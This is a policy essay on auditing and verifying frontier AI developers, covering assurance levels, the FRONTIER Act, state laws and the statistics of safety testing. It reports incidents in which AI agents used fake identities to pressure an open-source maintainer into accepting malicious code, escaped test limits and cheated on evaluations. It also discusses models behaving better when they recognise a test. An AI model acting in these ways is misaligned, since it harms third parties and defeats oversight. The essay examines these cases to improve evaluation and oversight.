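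The pilot was still some way short of AAL-2 because it lasted weeks, covered one system and left the repairs unchecked. The placements that began in the autumn, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI, are closer to AAL-2 in length or access, but working on site alone doesn't make an evaluator an auditor. No audit published by early December 2026 appears to meet the full description of AAL-2, which the authors had thought feasible by the middle of the year. The White House accord doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a few weeks at AAL-1 would apparently satisfy it.

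### How audits would spread

Voluntary audits depend on demand, and Brundage and colleagues look first to customers to provide it. At present, a careful developer spends more on safeguards than a careless one, but both can make the same claims and buyers can't tell them apart. If hospitals, banks and government departments preferred audited models, the careful developer would earn some return on that spending. Investors also have a reason to ask for audits, since one bad accident could sharply reduce the value of the whole industry.

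Insurers could also add pressure for audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. An insurer that trusted an audit could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, and those businesses would then press developers to get audited. Cyber insurance developed in roughly this way. The authors say it struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data. Some insurers are instead moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. These exclusions often need government approval, so the authors want governments to decide quickly and end the uncertainty about who bears the losses.

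These pressures are weakest where the danger is greatest. The paper accepts that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the "fundamentally uncertain risks" of developing frontier models. A bank may refuse to buy a model that leaks its data, but it has much less reason to care whether the developer runs an unsafe model in-house. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't focus on selling products. The paper therefore recommends that governments require audits for the AI they buy, especially in health and defence, and leaves open the possibility of a general legal duty to be audited.

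### Too few auditors, and too little agreement on the job

Critics object that the profession these plans rely on hardly exists. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that lacks one. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to files, and said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

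Audit methods are also unsettled. In August researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor may therefore not see how a model behaves with other users. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

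Brundage and colleagues concede most of this. They write that frontier AI auditing has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria, and that the field consists of a few specialised groups and government agencies. AVERI is small. When it launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted and planned a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its backers included the AI Underwriting Company and some employees of AI developers.

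The proposal is to begin audits while the profession is still developing. No single organisation needs all the skills, because a lead auditor can hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity or hacking and take responsibility for the whole audit. Large professional firms could team up with small AI testing groups. (Anthropic has since begun working with Accenture, the consulting firm, on embedded evaluation.) The proposal also includes training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills, and accrediting auditors with specialist grades. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their credentials, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can do with financial auditors in the United States.

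The proposal would also give auditors some legal protection. An auditing group is tiny compared with the company it examines, and one lawsuit over an unwelcome finding could ruin it. Without protection, auditors might reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need scrutiny. But under the proposal, the protection should not be so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

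This reply works better for the lower levels than for the higher ones. The OpenAI pilot shows that two people can find serious faults without a team that mirrors the developer's, but not that a profession of this size could watch several large companies continuously for years, as AAL-3 requires. The authors warn that if customers or governments demand more than auditors can deliver, auditors will cut corners. They want regular published figures on how many audits the field can do and how good those audits are, so that the demands stay realistic.

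More auditors would still not make developers act on audit findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her pointing to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Brundage and colleagues largely agree. In their scheme, an audit provides only the evidence, and other institutions must provide good standards and a reason to follow them. A private auditor can tell the board and the public that a required safeguard is missing, but can't order the company to switch off the model.

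## The case for verification required by law

A voluntary check lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. The developer decides what an outside reviewer may see, when the review starts and whether to repeat it. OpenAI's critics say it gave its embedded assessors less access than Altman had promised. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and Microsoft and Amazon never signed the White House accord.

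Supporters of legal verification think only a statute can fix the problems with voluntary verification. A statute can force a developer to hand over its records and let the government fine it for refusing. It can give an official the power to shut a model down, which no private auditor has. It can also cover companies that would never volunteer. Legislators can still weaken a statute, but a developer can't do so on its own whenever it likes.

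A law that requires audits does not make auditors more skilled. It has to rely on the same small profession as a voluntary scheme, unless the government does the audits itself.

### Licensed firms or government testers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the result it wanted, such as a ceiling on a particular risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete for customers and could try different methods, but one that failed to deliver the result would lose its licence.

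Licensed verification is meant to combine the force of law with the speed of a private firm. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. This risk seems high in AI because verifiers have so few potential clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so a strict verifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of its possible market. The scheme therefore depends on verifiers fearing the government more than losing a client.

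Others want the government to assess the models directly. Miller (2026) reports in *Rep. Gottheimer's Call for Mandatory AI Assessment Frameworks* that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, has called for mandatory assessments because he considers voluntary ones insufficient for such dangerous technology. A more specific bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers above a certain level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

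Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further. She wants AI companies to operate under federal charters that they would have to renew every ten years, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

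A government tester has no clients to lose and can use classified intelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few labs, a government-run assessment could also be faster than building a private profession. The government would still need specialists, and Brundage and colleagues say it has difficulty recruiting them.

The leading bill in Congress mixes the two approaches. Private organisations would do the checking, and the government would license them and keep an emergency power.

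### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It deals only with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Duties grow with the size of the company:

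| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
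| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The money figures cover the previous 36 months, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares startups.

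In an annual compliance audit, the auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any serious deviations, and assess whether the managers responsible for the framework had real power. The company would have to give the auditor access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but could require the auditor to work on company premises and could restrict note-taking. Within 30 days, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

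Breaking a published framework would then be unlawful, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the developer would still write the framework. Federal rules would set minimum requirements, and beyond those the developer could change its promises as long as it published a justification within 30 days of any significant change. Anthropic could probably have dropped its pledge to pause under these terms, since it published its reasons at the time.

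The bill adds a separate check of whether very large developers' safety frameworks are adequate. Suppose a framework promises two days of tests for biological-weapons knowledge before each release. A compliance auditor could confirm from the logs that the tests took place and report that the company had complied. An independent verification organisation, the bill's term for a licensed private verifier, would ask whether two days were enough and could recommend two months.

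The verifier would report at least every six months and would cover models the developer uses only in-house as well. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to its discretion. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get a bad finding softened first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was good enough. If the verifier later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that.

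The bill is weaker on enforcing recommendations, because it doesn't directly require a very large developer to make the recommended fixes, although later regulations might. The government could fine the developer for refusing access or failing to respond. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last no more than 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. A company that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

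Under the bill, the government would have great power in an emergency but much less before one. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier. Revisions that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The emergency power would also limit the government, because no federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Writing about an earlier draft, the legal think tank LawAI said that without such a power, the government might rely on legally doubtful powers that were not designed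 for AI and that give the company no due process. LawAI called this a serious problem.

An organisation seeking a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Licensed verifiers would also have to report where their money came from.

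The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, relied on obsolete methods or verified models that turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is clever because it gives the verifier a strong reason to document the faults it finds.

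The compliance auditor faces looser rules. It needs relevant expertise but no licence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

### Laws already on the books

Much of the bill builds on state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft, from which the FRONTIER Act came, with the state laws and found that its framework requirements "closely track" them. The larger difference is in who checks the developer:

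| Law | Who must comply | Who checks what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks | No compulsory outside audit; developers disclose their frameworks and report incidents | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside audit; developers make safety disclosures and report incidents, and a new state office has oversight | January 2027 |
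| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Independent auditors check compliance with safeguards every year | 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers assess themselves; signatories of the voluntary Code also bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions; the EU's AI Office can evaluate models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

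Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit both check only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass either one. Under the European Code, developers assess both whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them, but they make those assessments themselves and send them to the AI Office. They may also do without outside evaluators if they search for qualified ones and can't find any. While evaluators are scarce, that exception could apply more often than the requirement.

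The laws differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is much harder to treat as a routine business expense.

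Two Californian bills, described here in their 2025 forms, took other approaches. SB 813 was close to a regulatory market, but certification was voluntary. The state would designate private bodies to certify developers that applied, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

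### Federal law and the states

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the wider package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

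Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, defends a single national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, answered him at a debate on 1 December. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The wider bar in the June draft would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the narrower one in the FRONTIER Act has no end date. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

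Schruers has the better argument about paperwork, since five companies gain little from writing the same report for several states. But the states acted first, and a federal law that displaced the Illinois audits before its own system was working could leave a gap. Trahan's November revisions would avoid this by preserving any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which laws count as more protective, and the outline leaves plenty of room for lawsuits over that question.

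The bill has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her changes would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

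Gottheimer's commission is another obstacle. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the commission's chairs did not support the June draft. That draft had no pre-release review. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as relying entirely on private audits after training, without a federal veto. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer release a model without asking permission.

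### Bottlenecks, capture and slow standards

A legal duty to get approval works only if enough people are qualified to give it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Without the deadline, an understaffed agency could delay every new model for months, which developers fear.

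The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by delaying its requirement until verifiers exist. Very large developers would have a year to hire one after the government first licensed an organisation that could take on a client. The licensing rules could take 180 days, so the first assessments might not be due until about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if no good applicant came forward. But a single licence would start the one-year period for all very large developers. If that organisation could handle only two companies, the others would have no lawful verifier to hire, and the Under Secretary would be under pressure to license weaker applicants.

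Supporters can reply that nobody will build a large verification firm until somebody has to buy its services. Brundage and colleagues admit that voluntary demand is weakest for the most dangerous in-house work, and a legal deadline would create that demand. The bill also lets a verifier hire specialist subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers. Since there are only a handful of very large developers, a few good firms might be enough. This reply seems fair for audits every year or six months, but weaker for Gottheimer's kind of review if every release has to wait for it.

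The objection about regulatory capture is harder to answer. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at the Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and that a federal law modelled on them would therefore meet less resistance. So the industry helped write rules meant to require more than its own word, though this doesn't make the laws bad, since the companies know what is practical. Not everyone in the industry is content. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

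The government can also be captured. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the Secretary could issue or withhold an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. If the report is right, it is a reason to worry about giving Commerce sole charge of the licences.

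The bill partly guards against this. Verifiers could refer violations directly to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had chosen to take part. The state officials could sue developers, so a reluctant federal administration couldn't drop every case. People harmed by a catastrophe, however, could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity does not cover the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have some protection, but immunity this broad removes one of the usual penalties for careless work and leaves more to the licensing office.

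Finally, critics say that law is too slow for AI. Anthropic's discarded testing rules show how quickly a precise number can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers choose most methods, requires the government to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, and makes obsolete methods a ground for revoking a licence. These provisions answer the criticism well for testing methods, but the bill is much less flexible about whom it covers. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

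## The case that no outside check yet works

Private audits and legal verification both depend on someone being able to tell whether a model is safe enough. Sceptics doubt that anyone, inside or outside the companies, can do this yet. They accept that tests find faults, but they think a test that finds none is weak evidence about rare and severe failures. They also expect customers and officials to take such a result as proof of safety.

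### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a developer claims that its model takes a dangerous, unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 10,000. An evaluator sets the model 1,000 tasks and sees no such action. If n representative trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. The evaluator's test therefore supports only a limit of about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate the developer claimed.

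The rule comes from finding the highest failure rate at which a model would still pass every trial 5% of the time. If the model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To get p down to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure would raise the number to roughly 47,000.

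A failure rate of one in 10,000 is still high for a popular product, because a model that handled a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times daily. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the evaluator would need three million trials without a failure.

A computer can easily run 30,000 short question-and-answer tests. Long tasks for AI agents are harder to run at that scale, because each can take hours and produce a transcript that an expert may have to read. It is harder still to make the trials representative of the situations in which the model will be used.

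Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the general argument about the computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants. Someone who knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning, a tester would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give the program even odds of running for a billion more. Engineers can do less testing if they already have good reason to trust the program, but then most of their confidence comes from that reason, not from the test.

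Clean trials of a system also don't fully carry over to a repaired version, because a fix can introduce a new fault. An AI developer that retrains its model after a bad result has the same problem. Even when fixes work, further rounds of testing and repair improve reliability less and less, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In data from one command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

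They also warned that a reliability figure holds only for the environment where testers measured it, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research made a similar point about AI to NPR, saying it is very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

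The aircraft figures don't transfer directly to AI, where nobody has agreed on a tolerable failure rate. If the public would accept one minor lapse in 10,000 tasks, evaluators could in principle test for that. For an accident that might kill thousands of people, any acceptable rate would be so low that testing alone couldn't confirm it.

### Ten runs out of 122

A test that does find failures can be almost as hard to interpret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created several fake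 identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The models went out of bounds in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But none of the seven models is well described by this average. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 7%, and this calculation treats the five models as one.

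The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The interval therefore probably understates the real uncertainty.

The figures are also very weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by exceeding its limits, although agents sometimes exceeded their limits with correct instructions too. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

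The rate even depends on where in the transcript the test begins. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one particular point. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of the company's own records, roughly 481 million transcripts, which found only four serious cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems, or fewer than one in 100 million. But the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so in most of the others the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. The 83% that a critic could quote and the one in 100 million that the company could quote both come from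 real counts.

### When the instruments stop working

A large number of tests doesn't help if the score has lost its meaning. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three incompatible answers from the same data. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

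| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR's own measurement had failed, its judgement depended partly on numbers from the company it was checking. METR did publish all three figures, so readers could see the problem.

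Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may behave better when they do, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions in laboratory tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they think nobody is watching. AISI calls this an important limitation of its own work. It also undermines the rule of three, because if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the trials aren't representative, and 30,000 of them may provide no more evidence than 30.

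Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to think the setting is fake.

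No such advice exists for a model that behaves well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Improved training could explain the difference, or the newer models may have detected that they were in a test.

METR expects this ambiguity to grow. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's rather open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to evade detection. METR says evaluators could resolve this worry by telling better behaviour from better evasion, but only with deep access to the developer's internal systems, which tests before release don't provide.

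Evaluation still has some value. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on a task aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety. Sceptics can agree with Stosz and still think this evidence is too weak to justify a licence.

### Ritual and false comfort

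An audit that measures very little can still reassure people. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, wrote the classic account of this in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, he argued, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling the work. The organisation then rearranges itself to be easy to audit. The public feels reassured, but nobody has found out whether patients get better care. Scandals usually lead to demands for more auditing.

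Some arrangements in AI fit this description. The auditor under the White House accord checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, and Anthropic's yearly outside review covers procedure only. If a developer's policy required a committee to discuss every test report, an auditor could confirm from the minutes that the committee always met, but still not know whether the tests could detect the danger.

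"Audit washing" is more deliberate. A company uses a weak or narrow audit as cover for practices that a proper one would condemn. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of this in AI in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. The company could do it without lying, by announcing that outside experts had reviewed its model and leaving out how little they had seen.

METR wrote that nobody should treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight", partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions. METR says it changed none of them after OpenAI's review. Stating an AI Assurance Level on every report would also help prevent this misreading, but a company can leave both the level and the caveats out of its press release.

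Here the sceptics are warning about incentives, and the record so far is mixed. The August review found real weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but nobody outside the company confirmed the fixes.

### Better tests first, or a halt first

People who accept all these doubts can still disagree about how to respond. One option is to improve the measurements while development continues. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to give the public evidence on their internal incidents, including whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour. METR also wants to study whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught.

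AISI similarly paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

The weakness of this approach is that evaluations can fall behind the models. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological risk was out of date by the time it finished, and METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. Evaluators may never catch up if developers keep releasing models in the meantime, and the plan doesn't specify when a developer should wait for them.

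The other response is to stop building more powerful systems until somebody can check them. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, takes a version of this view. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its tests could not establish how risky its models were. Someone who favoured a halt could conclude from the same evidence that the company should have stopped.

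Supporters of a halt have to say what evidence would end it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in complex software. If AI developers had to meet that standard by testing, the halt might never end. A halt would also need checking, because a company could go on training in secret. Outsiders could look for this in records of computing power, without having to predict how any model would behave.

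### What outsiders can verify anyway

Many safety norms, like a ban on secret training, concern what the company does. Outsiders can verify facts about the company even when they can't forecast what its models will do.

In the inquiry into its own incident, AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. But it did establish that internet access was on, that the filters were off, that nobody had built live monitoring for the evaluation, and that staff had ended every run within an hour of the alert. An inspector could have discovered the lack of live monitoring before the first run. If a norm had required such monitoring, the inspector could have shown a breach without any statistics.

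Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover facts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins, but missed another batch in which the model had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Without METR's involvement, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

This reply to the sceptics works well for adherence, but less well for adequacy. A developer's good process is only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini worked out that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer with eight safe models behind it would have a one-in-ten chance of failing with the ninth. That estimate is probably optimistic, because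 the formula assumes that each product resembles the last, and developers build each new frontier model to do things its predecessor couldn't. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Evidence about containment gives somewhat more assurance, because an inspector can check a network more easily than a model's intentions, and a computer with no internet connection will hold a badly behaved model as well as a good one. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. But OpenAI's test environment also restricted internet access, and its models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about.

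Verification is more conclusive when it finds a breach than when it finds none. If the records show that a company skipped a promised test, its claim to have kept the norm is false. An outside body could also certify that a developer had kept a particular rule, but with present methods it couldn't certify that a frontier model will never cause a catastrophe.

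## Can facts show that a developer broke its own norms?

A single record can prove that a developer broke a norm, but only if the norm rules something out. Many norms don't until somebody makes their wording precise, so an auditor has to do that before asking for any files.

Take an invented promise: "We test our models for biological-weapons knowledge before release." An auditor could turn it into something that facts can refute in four steps:

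1. State the claim so that it could be false. The promise leaves open which models it covers and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. A usable version would be: "The company finished these tests on every version of every model before any customer could use it."
2. Name the record that would show the claim to be false. Here two dates for each version are enough: when the tests ended and when customers got access.
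3. Say who holds the record. Anyone can look up when a product came out, but usually only the company and its testers know when the tests ended.
4. Set the test in advance. If any version reached customers before its tests ended, the company broke the norm. A missing test record should count as a breach too, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping poor records.

Two people with the same file would then reach the same answer, whatever they thought of the company. They might still disagree about whether the tests were adequate.

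In practice, a lot depends on who holds the records of what the developer did. Outsiders with their own copy can contradict the developer without its help. If the developer has the only copy, outsiders need access, a court order or an admission from the developer.

### Three norms that facts can test, and one that they can't

OpenAI has said publicly that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment" and that it monitors its models. The companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023 promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". OpenAI also says that during reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by trial and error, it aims to keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The table applies the four steps to these three norms, and then to a promise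 of "appropriate safeguards".

| Norm | Claim that could be false | Record that would refute it | Who holds the record | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run in a "highly isolated environment", with monitoring | Agents under test reach only approved systems, and staff learn within an hour if one reaches anything else | Network logs and the times of alerts | OpenAI, and the owner of any system an agent reaches | One unapproved connection, or one that staff learned of too late |
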